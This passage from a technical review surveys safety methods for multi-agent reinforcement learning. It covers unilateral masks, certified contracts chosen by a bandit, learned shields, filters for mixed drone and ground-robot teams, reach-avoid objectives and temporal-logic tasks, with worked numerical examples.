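A central shield allows the three safe combinations, including the best one, (1,0). If each agent instead has a mask, a list of allowed actions that must be safe whatever the other agent does, then neither agent may choose 1, because the other might do the same, and only (0,0) is left. Adalat and colleagues call such masks factorised, but this report uses the term "unilateral" because ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' factored shields divide up space instead.

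The right-of-way algorithm is less restrictive. Starting from (0,0), it keeps the best combination only if it processes agent 1 first, in which case it allows agent 1 both actions and agent 2 only 0. The algorithm does not use rewards, so the choice of order is arbitrary. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, the best combination is sure to remain available.

### Doors that somebody has to hold

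In a larger example, Pressure Plate, a runner must pass through two doors to reach a goal. Each door stays open only while another agent, its holder, stands on a plate. The safety rule keeps the runner from getting trapped. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always have a way back through any door it has entered.

The runner can't guarantee this alone, because a holder might walk away. No unilateral masks exist for the rule, so Adalat and colleagues used a stricter substitute that never lets the runner enter a doorway. The substitute is perfectly safe, but it also prevents the runner from ever reaching its goal.

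Under the contract, each holder must not leave its plate before the runner reaches the goal, and the runner must obey the return-route rule. The runner's mask can then allow it through an open door. The contract does not appear to require a holder to step onto its plate in the first place, so a team that never opened a door would also satisfy it. Rewards give the agents a separate incentive to move, since holders earn reward for approaching their plates and the runner earns it for approaching the goal.

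A contract is a list of promises, one for each agent, and each promise is a safety rule about things such as "holder 1 has not left its plate". An algorithm certifies the whole list at once:

1. It checks that the promises together imply the team's safety rule.
2. It turns each promise into an automaton and combines these automata with the model of the environment.
3. It removes unsafe states round by round, as for a central shield. But a state now survives only if every agent can have a non-empty mask such that all combinations of allowed actions lead to surviving states.
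4. It certifies the contract if the starting state survives.

If several sets of masks would work, the algorithm takes the one that allows the most individual actions in total.

Unlike the cars, agents may rely on each other in a circle. The certificate is still valid because all promises hold at the start, and as long as they hold, every combination of allowed actions preserves them for another step. This is an invariant proof, as in Lamport's work on programs. The agents don't need to communicate while they act, but each must be able to work out its current mask from its own observations.

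### Choosing a contract by its reward

Several contracts may be safe but lead to very different rewards. Adalat and colleagues therefore first certify a library of contracts and then choose among them during training. They treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. The team trains under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes and records the average return. After trying each contract once, it always picks the one with the highest value of

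average return + β √(log(1 + n) / N).

N is the number of blocks under that contract, and n is the total for all contracts or 1, whichever is larger. The second term favours contracts with little recent data, and β determines how strongly. Older results count for less, because a contract that did badly with beginners may suit trained agents. After 14 blocks, a result has about half its original weight. The team changes contracts only between episodes, so every episode has a valid certificate from start to finish.

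The researchers tested the method on six tasks:

| Task | Safety rule | Reward | Contracts considered | Certified | Unilateral masks possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Keep a safe, limited gap | Dense | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Connector | Keep reserved routes clear | Dense | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Flatland | No train is ever deadlocked | Dense | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempt to pick up food | Sparse | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
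| Pressure Plate | Keep a way back for the runner | Dense | 2 | 1 | No |
| RWARE (warehouse) | Make way for robots with requested shelves | Sparse | 1,369 | 16 | No |

The bandit had less choice than the number of certified contracts suggests. In any task, at most two of the retained contracts required more than the safety rule itself, and in the warehouse none did. Adalat and colleagues also call the foraging library small, although that task had the most certified contracts. The bandit therefore probably chose among far fewer than 390, and in Pressure Plate it had no choice.

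In the warehouse, an empty robot must not stay in the way of a robot carrying a requested shelf. Whether it gets out of the way depends on how both robots move in the same step. In some states, no action is safe against everything the other robot might do, so a unilateral mask would leave the empty robot with no allowed actions. In Connector, agents draw paths on a grid, and an agent can't force a teammate off its reserved route.

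Foraging shows why allowing fewer actions can help. Two agents must pick up an item that is too heavy for one, and an attempt by one agent alone counts as a violation. A unilateral mask must therefore forbid every attempt, so the team stays safe but never earns a reward. Masks that allow a joint attempt must require both agents to take part at that moment, because if either could do something else, the other might try alone and fail. A shield that allows as many actions as possible would rule the attempt out. A stricter contract can require the attempt, so that the shield helps the team reach its goal.

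The Flatland test is tiny compared with the competition railways. Two trains of equal speed meet on a single track in a grid of seven by three cells. They have 12 steps to arrive, and there are no breakdowns. Contracts can include promises that one train will yield to the other. Trains earn 1 for each cell of progress and 5 for arriving, and lose 0.01 per step and 5 for a deadlock. This dense reward gives them a reason to set off. Because the shield rules out deadlock, the size of the deadlock penalty doesn't matter much here, although it was critical for the competition teams.

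In the three tasks where unilateral masks exist, teams with contracts earned more reward than teams with those masks. The teams with contracts also came close to the reward of a team with a central policy and a central shield. Each result comes from only three training runs of a million steps. Choosing contracts added no significant training time, not counting the time needed to build the library.

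Adalat and colleagues prove that every certified contract is safe if the model of the environment is accurate. They also prove that if the library contains a contract that allows the best safe policy, the best policy under some contract in the library earns as much reward. They don't prove that the bandit will find this contract or that the agents will learn the policy. The search combines only conditions that the designers have defined, such as "train 1 yields to train 2". If a useful promise needs a condition that they haven't defined, the team remains safe but may never do well.

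Sparse rewards also make it harder to choose a contract. A suitable contract looks useless if the agents happen to earn nothing in its first few episodes. In the foraging task, the researchers set β to zero so that the team wouldn't keep returning to contracts with low rewards. This saves time, but the team may then never retry a good contract that happened to earn little in its first block of episodes. By contrast, *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields that enforce liveness as well as safety, though only for policies already trained.

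### Shields that accept some risk

If outcomes depend partly on chance, it may be impossible to rule out a violation completely. A robot on a slippery floor near a cliff always has some probability of sliding over the edge. A shield that allowed no risk would have to keep the robot well away from the cliff, even if its goal were there.

A probabilistic shield allows actions whose risk stays below a threshold. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single agent crosses a slippery grid with lava, and the threshold, either 1% or 0.1%, determines how far it must stay from the lava. Small risks from each action can still add up to a large risk over a whole run. If every step carried a risk of 0.1%, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 steps would be 63%. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks how much risk the agent may still take,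 which guarantees that the total probability of an unsafe state stays below a chosen bound.

These methods require known probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates them during training and keeps updating the shield. The agent must then try some actions the shield doesn't yet allow, because the estimates can't improve otherwise.

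Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply a softer version to teams. Their shield multiplies the probability of each action by its estimated chance of being safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of going and a 10% chance of waiting, and going is safe half the time while waiting is always safe. The shielded agent still has about an 82% chance of going (0.45 / 0.55), and its chance of staying safe rises only from 55% to 59%. The method never lowers expected safety, but it doesn't guarantee safety at any particular step. It interferes little with progress because it often leaves a risky action likely.

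### Learning the shield itself

Writing a model of the environment is difficult even for simple grids. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate models in 2022. Their later work, *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025), learns the shield from violations during training instead of using a model.

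Each agent i has a neural network that gives every action aᵢ a safety score Fᵢ between 0 and 1, and the agent may choose any action that scores above 0.5. For two agents, the training combines the scores into a prediction for the joint action:

F(a₁, a₂) = max( D(a₁, a₂), min(F₁(a₁), F₂(a₂)) ).

D is another network, which the agents don't use when they act. The algorithm trains F to be close to 0 for joint actions that caused a violation and 1 for all others.

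Adalat and colleagues' small example shows how this works. When both agents choose 1, F must be close to 0, so at least one agent must give its action 1 a low score. Suppose agent 2 does. The combination (0,1) is still safe, and D can account for that, so agent 2's low score doesn't make the prediction wrong. Agent 1 keeps both its actions, and the agents have in effect learned that agent 1 has the right of way. As with the hand-built version, nothing ensures that the right agent gets it.

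Melcer and colleagues tested the method on a grid map and on two kitchens from the game Overcooked, where two cooks share a cramped space. In all three, unsafe actions per episode fell to zero by the end of training. On the map, agents without a learned shield first learned to end episodes early by colliding, to avoid the small penalty for each step. The learned shield soon blocked this shortcut, and agents trained with it then earned more reward than those trained by the other methods.

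In the kitchens, agents without a shield kept colliding until late in training. Melcer and colleagues write that a large collision penalty made agents "afraid" to move at all, and these agents never learned to cook. Agents with the learned shield received nearly as much reward as those without one.

The method assumes that every state has a safe action, so it doesn't work where there are dead ends (which Melcer and colleagues call deadlocks). The robot that approaches a wall too fast violates nothing until it crashes, so the training data would label the earlier move that made the crash unavoidable as safe. The networks also always give at least one action the top score of 1, so that an agent always has an option. In a dead end, the shield would approve an action that leads to a crash.

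Melcer and colleagues suggest learning a separate estimate of which states are dead ends and treating moves into them as violations. This resembles how engineers compute a shield from a model by repeatedly removing states, but a learned estimate contains errors. If it classifies even one unsafe action as safe, a dead end looks like an ordinary state, and the states that lead to it may too. In a team, whether a state is a dead end can also depend on what the other agents' shields allow, which changes throughout training.

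## A team of aerial and ground robots

Most of the filters and shields described so far protected teams of identical agents, so a single safety margin could suit every member. *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2026) trains a mixed team of two drones and one wheeled ground robot in simulation. The robots search a 10-by-10-metre area for three randomly placed targets. A target counts as covered once any robot comes within 1.5 metres of it.

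### Two kinds of motion

The ground robot's action sets its forward speed and turning speed directly, up to 1 metre and 1 radian per second. It can stop within one time step of 0.1 seconds, but it can't move sideways. A drone's action is a force, which changes its velocity gradually in any direction. Along each axis,

v(next) = v + (u/m − cv)Δt,

where u is the force (at most 1 newton), m is the mass (1 kilogram) and c is the drag (0.25 per second). According to this formula, a drone under full force approaches 4 metres per second along each axis. At 2 metres per second it needs about 1.5 metres to stop, even with full force in reverse.

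The drones also have a longer sensing range, detecting targets up to 3 metres away, while the ground robot detects them only up to 1.5 metres away. At that distance a target already roughly counts as covered, so the ground robot's own sensor can hardly guide it there, and it has to rely on luck or its teammates. Robots within 4.5 metres of each other exchange messages, each a list of 16 numbers, and learn how to use them during training.

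Each robot's policy starts with a graph attention network, which combines the robot's observations with those of its neighbours and learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The result goes into a policy head, the final layers that produce the action. Drones and ground robots have separate heads because drones output a force and ground robots output a wheel speed. Calzolari and colleagues trained the team with MAPPO and a central critic.

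### A filter that assumes the worst

The safety filter multiplies a proposed action by 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.25, 0.1 or 0, using the largest factor that keeps the robot away from every place its neighbours could reach during the step. It assumes each neighbour can move at up to 10 metres per second, regardless of its actual motion, and so could travel up to 1 metre in 0.1 seconds. Adding the two robots' radii (0.5 metres each) and a margin of 0.05 metres gives a minimum distance of 2.05 metres between centres, although the robots would touch only at 1 metre.

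Suppose the ground robot is driving east at full speed towards a drone hovering 2.1 metres ahead. A full step would bring it to 2.0 metres, which is too close. Factors of 0.8 and 0.6 also fail, but a factor of 0.4 passes, leaving it 2.06 metres away. At the next step only a factor of 0 passes. The ground robot stops with more than a metre of free floor in front of it, and it can't get any closer while the drone hovers there.

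The assumed speed of the neighbour determines how much space the filter wastes:

| Assumed top speed | Closest permitted distance between centres | Free space between bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s (ground robot's actual limit) | 1.15 m | 0.15 m |
| 4 m/s (drone's actual limit along an axis) | 1.45 m | 0.45 m |
| 10 m/s (value in the experiment) | 2.05 m | 1.05 m |

The filter is therefore very conservative towards slow neighbours. The simulation is also two-dimensional, so the ground robot can't simply drive underneath the drone.

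A filter that only scales actions cannot steer a robot around an obstacle. If it multiplies forward speed and turning speed by the same factor, the ground robot follows the same curve more slowly. The detour has to come from the policy. If the policy keeps outputting straight-ahead motion, the robot stays where it is.

The same filter is too permissive for fast drones. A factor of 0 stops the ground robot, but it only switches off a drone's force, and the drone keeps gliding. Suppose two drones fly head-on, each at 2 metres per second. When they are 2.3 metres apart, the filter still permits full force, because after the step each will be about 2.1 metres from the other's present position. But together they need about 3 metres to stop, and they will touch after closing 1.3 metres. They are already in a dead end, and the filter can't detect it because it checks only one step ahead. MAMPS avoided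 this by checking that every robot could still brake to a stop.

### What each part of the reward added

Each robot's reward at every step is

1.0 × distance + 1.0 × goal + 1.0 × collision + 0.1 × messages.

The distance part is how many metres closer the robot has come to the nearest target. The goal part is 10 for covering a target, and the collision part is −8 for a collision. The message part adds, for each teammate, 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between the two robots' messages, so robots get a higher reward if their messages differ.

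Calzolari and colleagues added these parts one at a time, which is not the same as removing each from the full reward. They tested every version in 200 environments for 100 steps:

- **Distance only.** The robots covered hardly any targets, and their behaviour stayed largely random.
- **Goal reward added.** They typically covered one or two of the three targets, with large differences between environments.
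- **Collision penalty added.** The learning curve barely changed, and the robots again covered one or two targets.
- **Message reward added.** The usual number of targets was still one or two, but the drones and the ground robot shared the work more evenly.

The paper gives no collision counts for any version, so the effect of the penalty on safety is unknown. The penalty probably made little difference because the filter prevented most of the collisions that would have triggered it. The experiments also did not include a run without the filter, so it is unclear how much the filter reduced progress.

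The full reward produced the highest totals in training, but this doesn't show that the team did better, because the totals include the reward for messages. With two teammates, that part can add 0.2 per step, or 20 over 100 steps, as much as covering two targets. Random messages would receive about 94% of that, since the squared cosine between two random 16-number vectors averages 1/16.

Every version included the distance reward, so the sparse goal reward was never used alone. Surprisingly, the distance reward achieved little by itself. Its printed formula has the sign reversed and would reward robots for moving away from targets. This may be only a misprint, but the same mistake in the program would explain the failure. The formula also doesn't exclude targets that the team has already covered, so a robot that leaves one to look for the next initially loses reward.

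### Different stopping distances

The two drones in the illustration collide because the filter ignores how long they take to stop. In *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a filter based on stopping. They simulated teams of five types of robot, from robots that can accelerate in any direction to cars that can't reverse. A hand-written controller steered the robots, so the results are about filters, not learning.

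Their filter mixes the proposed action with a braking manoeuvre that suits the type of robot:

u = u_brake + λ(u_proposed − u_brake).

With λ at 1 the robot does what the controller proposed, and with λ at 0 it brakes fully. The filter picks the largest λ on a fixed list after which every pair of nearby robots can still brake to a standstill without coming too close. The table shows the results for 30 robots in an 11-by-11-metre area, over 50 trials:

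| Method | Robots that arrived | Trials with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Braking model for each type | 85.6% | 0% |
| One braking model for all types | 75.8% | 28% |
| Barrier filter without a braking check | 90.2% | 86% |
| Barrier filter with worst-case neighbours | 6.7% | 100% |

Using one braking model for all robot types made the team both less safe and less successful. On the same situations, in about 11% of decisions the common model approved an action that the type-specific models rejected, while the opposite happened in fewer than 0.5%. A designer can't fix this by increasing the margin for every robot without slowing down the ones that brake well.

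Worst-case assumptions performed even worse here than in the illustration. Almost no robots reached their destinations, and every trial still had a violation, probably because robots surrounded by large forbidden regions had no permitted action left.

Kim and colleagues avoid worst-case assumptions by making all robots in an interacting group use the same λ. When each robot chose its own, some choices in 26 of the 50 trials with 30 robots passed each robot's own check but failed when combined. The common λ removed these failures, but robots near others had to brake fully in 8.6% of steps instead of 0.7%. One tightly constrained robot slows its neighbours, as with the drones that all adopted the largest z.

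### Unequal burdens of giving way

Barrier filters for identical robots usually divide the work of avoiding a collision equally. In *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how an equal split affects a mixed team. Among 30 robots, those that could accelerate in any direction had no permitted action in 0.21% of steps, compared with 13.47% for cars that couldn't reverse.

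Suppose two robots must together produce 3 units of acceleration away from each other, and one can manage 4 units while the other can manage 1. An equal split requires 1.5 from each, which the weaker robot can't deliver. Kim and colleagues calculate each robot's limit in the current situation and would cap the weaker one's share at a third. Within these limits, they give more of the work to the robot that can more easily return to its intended course. This reduced the figure for forward-only cars to 6.62% and hardly affected the most agile robots (0.23%). Much of the remaining problem probably comes from robots with several neighbours, because the requirements for avoiding each one can conflict.

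These percentages measure how often the filter finds an answer, not how many more robots arrived because of the new split. The filter's arrival rates cover only the complete method. With it, 89.6% of 30 robots arrived, with an average of 5.1 violations per trial. Without a filter, the result depended on how strongly the controller favoured the goal over keeping away from others. A goal weight of 0.9 led to 87.1% arrivals and 59.7 violations, and a weight of 0.1 led to 15.5% arrivals and 1.0 violations.

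A yielding matrix, like the one for crossing corridors, lets the designer decide which robot gives way, but a mixed team also needs a check that the chosen robot can yield in time.

### Different rates of reaching reward

Robots of different types can also disturb each other's learning. In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with its own goals and type of motion. All three types share the network layers that interpret their surroundings, but each has its own memory, action and value layers. A type that earns much larger rewards can dominate the updates to the shared layers, so Chang and colleagues normalise values and advantages separately for each type.

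*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) uses a similar remedy for a single policy that controls different four-legged robots. The method tracks the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of each type's returns and divides the type's rewards by that range if it exceeds 1. Dividing all of a type's rewards by the same number reduces its influence on training, but the collision penalty and the arrival reward shrink equally, so the designer still has to choose the trade-off between them for each type. In SHRED, for example, a vehicle's collision penalty doubles if the vehicle hits a pedestrian.

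Some robots also have fewer chances to earn a reward. In *Collaborative Task and Path Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Teams using Multi-Agent PPO*, Rubio, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained three robots for planetary exploration on a 32-by-32 grid. Each robot has one or both of two skills. Some targets need both skills at once, so two specialists have to meet there. The robots share the reward for each completed target, but each also receives a small attraction reward that grows as it approaches an unfinished target matching its skills. A specialist receives the attraction reward from fewer targets than a robot with both skills.

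Rubio and colleagues also penalise the robots for movement and for time spent. They warn that with these penalties the robots can learn to stay still early in training, even though collisions carry no penalty. They therefore first train the robots to find suitable targets without either penalty, then add both.

### One policy or several

A shared policy learns from every robot's experience, but it may treat different robots as if they were the same. *CASH* (Fu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three robots that differed in speed and water capacity and had to put out two fires. The table gives success rates after training with MAPPO. The new teams included robots with capabilities outside the training range.

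| Policy | Teams like those in training | New teams |
|---|---|---|
| Common policy, capabilities not stated | 21% | 15% |
| Common policy, capabilities as input | 71% | 43% |
| CASH | 71% | 68% |

In CASH, a second network generates the final layers of each robot's policy from that robot's observations and the whole team's capabilities. Success varied widely between training runs, but just giving the policy each robot's capabilities made a large difference. In a separate comparison on fixed teams, training an individual policy for each robot was slower than training CASH and earned slightly less reward. Individual policies also can't control a robot that wasn't there in training, and the separate networks that MACPO updates one by one have the same drawback.

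Whether robots should behave differently from one another depends partly on the team reward. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) analyses a simple model in which each robot divides one unit of effort among several targets. Suppose there are three robots and three targets. A target's score is the largest effort any robot puts into it, and the team earns the average score. The team then earns 1 if each robot concentrates on a different target, but at most 1/3 if all the robots must divide their effort in the same way. Calzolari and colleagues' search is similar, because a second robot at the same target adds nothing. If a target's score were instead the average effort, specialisation would gain nothing.

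Robots that share a network can still specialise if they can observe enough about their different situations. Amir and colleagues found in their experiments that the advantage of separate policies disappeared as observations became richer. The difficulty of the task also matters. When Hu and colleagues measured differences between units during training in the game StarCraft, the differences often didn't match the types of unit in easier battles, but did in harder ones. A shared policy that works in an easy test may therefore fail in a harder task.

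Sharing a policy can also create a safety problem when robots' sensors differ. *DC-Ada* (Alqithami, 2026) points out that a policy trained with all sensors may treat a missing distance reading as free space. The paper tests a fixed common policy at four levels of sensor difference, along with several remedies, including small adapters that adjust each robot's observations. No remedy was best in all three tasks. The adapters helped most with completing a mapping task when the sensors differed severely. The main results cover reward and task completion, so they don't show whether robots with missing sensors collided more often.

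### Mixed and uniform teams

No controlled comparison of mixed and uniform teams under safety constraints appears to exist. Such a comparison would have to keep the task, filter and reward weights the same and change only the robots, for instance by replacing Calzolari and colleagues' ground robot with a third drone. Kim and colleagues compared filters on the same mixed teams, which shows that ignoring differences between robots leads to worse results, but not how much harder a mixed team is to control than a uniform one.

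The closest result comes from Chang and colleagues, who compared a driving policy trained among learning pedestrians and cyclists with one trained among other vehicles and scripted pedestrians. On 80 traffic situations with many difficult interactions, the first scored 67.5 and the second 54.2. On a broader set of 335, the scores were 70.1 and 66.7. Training with different kinds of road users evidently helped the vehicles deal with them. But the road users had separate goals rather than a common task, and training penalized collisions without using a cost budget or a safety filter.

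## One objective for reaching the goal and avoiding failure

Designers of mixed teams still have to decide how many arrivals offset one collision, sometimes separately for each type of robot. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) avoid this decision by replacing the sum of rewards and penalties with the objective of reaching a target without failing first. Control engineers call this a reach-avoid problem. They developed their algorithm mainly for single agents.

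### Two margins

The designer supplies two functions of the state s. The target margin l(s) is positive outside the target and zero or negative inside it. The failure margin g(s) is positive in a failure state, such as a collision, and zero or negative elsewhere. The value of a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … is

min over t of max{ l(s_t), g(s₀), g(s₁), …, g(s_t) }.

At each moment, the formula takes the larger of the current target margin and the worst failure margin so far. It then takes the lowest of these values across all moments. The result is zero or negative only if the robot reaches the target without having failed by then. Reaching the target after a crash doesn't count, because the crash stays in the maximum from then on. Def-MARL, the method for drones in a corridor, also takes the worst safety value over a run, but it adds up the task cost.

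This objective gives a robot no incentive to stand still early in training. Suppose l is the distance to the goal, lower values are better, and a robot starts 4 metres away. If it never moves, its value is 4. If it gets within 1 metre and then crashes, its value is 1, because the objective counts the closest it got before the crash. The drawback is that the objective also gives a robot no incentive to avoid a crash once it can no longer reach its goal.

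### Updates on a row of cells

To learn the value of each state, Hsu and colleagues repeatedly apply the update

V(s) ← (1 − γ) max{ l(s), g(s) } + γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } },

where s′ is the best state the robot can reach in one step. They interpret γ as Littman did, as the probability that the episode continues. The first term is the value if the run ends now.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of cells towards a goal at one end. Let l be −1 at the goal and the number of cells to the goal elsewhere, let g be −1 everywhere, and let γ be 0.9. The values start at max{l, g}. In the first round, the value of the cell next to the goal becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. In the second round, the value of the cell two steps from the goal becomes 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.52.

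| Cells to the goal | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.10 | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.10 | 1.29 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.10 | 2.29 | 1.56 | 0.25 |

If the cell two steps from the goal contained a pit with g = 1, its value would be 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. The value of every cell behind the pit would then also stay positive.

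The update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of values closer together. If the two sets differ by at most D, taking the maximum or minimum with the same number can't increase the difference, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γD. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same values from any starting point.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the solution isn't unique. For a robot that can only stay where it is, with l = 2 and g = −1, the equation becomes V = max{−1, min{2, V}}, and every number from −1 to 2 solves it. The solution −0.5 would certify that the robot reaches the goal, although it never does. With γ below 1, the only solution is 2.

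Discounting also makes the result conservative. The value if the run ends now is never lower than the true value, because the robot may do better by continuing. Mixing it in can therefore only raise the result, so the robot can reach the goal safely from any state with a negative value. But some states that allow safe arrival get positive values. In the table, the robot can reach the goal from four cells away, but the value there is 0.25. With γ at 0.99, it would be −0.86. As γ approaches 1, the set of states with negative values grows towards the full set that allows safe arrival. But Hsu and colleagues found learning extremely slow if γ was high from the start, so in several experiments they raised it gradually from 0.8.

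### Distance as a signal

A margin of 1 outside the goal and −1 inside it would describe the same task, but all four cells would start with the value 1, which wouldn't indicate which way the robot should go. Using distance as the margin turns the sparse goal into a graded signal, with values that point towards the goal before the robot has ever reached it. The size of the margin also affects how conservative the result is. With the flat margin and γ at 0.9, the fourth cell would end at −0.31 and be certified.

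Distance to the goal is a poor guide when the direct path is blocked. A robot that is next to its goal but behind a wall has a small margin, and the values it learns early in training favor staying there. As γ approaches 1, only the sign of the margin affects which states count as successes, so a poorly chosen margin delays learning without changing the task. The value also reflects the best moment in a run, so backing out of a narrow aisle is penalized much less than it would be with a reward for progress.

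A team could use the largest distance of any member from its goal as the target margin, which would be zero or negative only when every member is at its goal. But if three drones have 5, 2 and 1 metres to go, only the first can improve the margin by moving. The other two get no signal, much like the drones waiting behind the gap in Def-MARL's corridor.

### From a point to two cars

Hsu and colleagues compared their reach-avoid objective with ordinary Q-learning on a task in which a point drifts upwards and can steer left or right. Q-learning received a sparse signal for reaching the target and a penalty for hitting an obstacle. It did well with a penalty of 1 and learned much more slowly with 0.1. When the researchers placed two thin obstacles in the way, the Q-learning policies ran into them from below, even when training episodes ended at a collision. The reach-avoid policy steered around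 the obstacles from almost every position where avoiding them was possible.

The guarantee of conservative values holds for exact tables, but neural networks can break it. For a simulated lunar lander, the network had a 20% false-success rate, where it predicted safe arrival but its own policy failed. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the network as an "untrusted oracle". Before the robot takes an action, a simulator checks whether the learned policy could still reach the target safely afterwards. For a simulated car, this check cut the false-success rate from 6.6–7.9% to zero, though it requires an accurate simulator.

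Their only test with two learning agents was a game in which one car tries to reach a target before another car catches it. In the update, the attacker picks the action with the lowest value, assuming the defender will respond with the action that raises that value most. The false-success rate was 23.3%. The researchers then took starting positions from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender and tried up to 59,049 fixed sequences of defender moves per round. In a third of these positions, at least one sequence stopped the attacker. The reliability of one agent's predicted safety therefore depended on how well the other had learned to play.

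### Arriving and staying

A reach-avoid run counts as a success at the moment of arrival, even if a crash is unavoidable right afterwards. This is a problem for teams, because the first robots to arrive often have to stay at their goals until the others arrive.

Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, train in two steps. First they find the states inside the target from which a vehicle can safely stay there forever. Then they solve a reach-avoid problem with only those states as the target. In simulation, an air taxi had to reach a drop-off point near a building and two other aircraft in worst-case wind. A plain reach-avoid policy entered the target safely in 98.9% of trials but never stayed, because it arrived too fast. The two-step policy arrived and stayed in 93.0%. When a tractor had to drive alongside a moving harvester, the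 plain policy arrived and stayed in 73.5% of trials and the two-step policy in 99.3%. Only one vehicle learned in each task.

### Random motion and cost

If motion is partly random, a robot may be unable to guarantee arrival, and a designer may instead ask for a minimum probability of success. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, keep this probability above a threshold p while reducing a running cost such as energy. In the notation used above, their values satisfy

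V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), γ E[V(s′)] } },

where E is the average over the next states. In the simplest version, l is −1 in the target and positive elsewhere, and g is 1 in a failure state and −1 elsewhere. Pan and colleagues prove that if V(s) is negative, the probability of safe arrival is at least −V(s).

This bound can be far below the true probability of success. Suppose the next step leads to the target with probability 0.9 and to failure with probability 0.1. With γ at 0.99, V is 0.99 × (0.1 − 0.9), or about −0.79, so the method certifies a 79% chance of success instead of 90%. The gap is larger when the target is far away. If a robot always arrives safely after 200 steps, the bound is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the arrival time. The result is a better estimate but no longer a guaranteed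 bound.

They trained single robots in simulation and compared their formula with an older one that gives 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. Both versions included the correction. The running robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, had 10% random noise in their actions. The table shows how often the robots reached the target:

| Task | Older, sparse formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 43.9% | 79.9% |
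| Hopper | 32.2% | 94.3% |
| PointGoal | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| FixedWing | 47.1% | 87.6% |

Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to the graded margin, but once the values have settled, that margin matters only where failure outweighs success. A robot that stands still in a safe place gets 0 wherever it is, because 0 is below any positive margin. The older formula also gives crashing and standing still the same value, whereas the new one makes crashing worse, which may explain part of the gain. This change protects robots that can't reach the goal, but it also brings back a reason for robots early in training to stand still.

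With equal training, the new method also reached the target more often than RC-PPO, an earlier method for motion without randomness (78.5% against 62.3% on PointGoal, and 88.7% against 74.0% on FixedWing). The threshold p still needed tuning. With p at 0, Hopper barely moved, because standing still had the lowest cost. With p between 0.1 and 0.7, it usually reached the target at moderate extra cost, and from 0.8 upwards the cost rose sharply for little gain.

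### Rules as automata

Reach-avoid covers a single target, but many tasks have several stages or rules that continue after arrival. Linear temporal logic can express these with operators such as G for "always" and F for "eventually". "Always avoid hazards and eventually reach the goal" becomes

G ¬hazard ∧ F goal.

Plain reach-avoid means "no hazard until the goal", so it permits hazards afterwards. For episodes of finite length, *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a combined requirement to reach the goal and avoid hazards throughout. A policy violates this requirement if it briefly steps on a hazard, even if it later reaches the goal, or if it stays safe but never reaches the goal.

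A program can translate such a formula into an automaton. The automaton here needs three states: "under way", "arrived" and "failed". Reaching the goal moves it from "under way" to "arrived", and a hazard moves it permanently to "failed". Only "arrived" is an accepting state. The learning agent observes its surroundings and the automaton's state, which records the parts of the task the agent has completed.

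The agent earns 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state at the end of the episode, and 0 otherwise. Its average reward then equals the probability of satisfying the formula, so the objective needs no penalty weight. But the reward is extremely sparse, since crashing, standing still and turning back just before the goal all earn 0.

For tasks that never end, such as "visit the charging bay again and again", the agent instead earns a reward of 1 at every accepting step. The discount factor γ then affects which policy has the highest return. Suppose one policy visits the bay ten times in a row and then gets stuck forever, while another visits it every 50 steps without end. Only the second satisfies the task. With γ at 0.99, the discounted return is about 9.6 for the first policy and 1.5 for the second. With γ at 0.999, the returns are about 10.0 and 19.5. A discount factor close enough to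 1 ranks the policies correctly, but how close it must be depends on the environment, which the agent has not yet learned.

### No fixed number of samples is enough

Yang, Littman and Carbin proved a more basic limit in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2022). They showed that an algorithm can guarantee, with high probability, a nearly optimal policy after a preset number of samples only for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. The number of samples may depend on the size of the environment, the formula and the required accuracy, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

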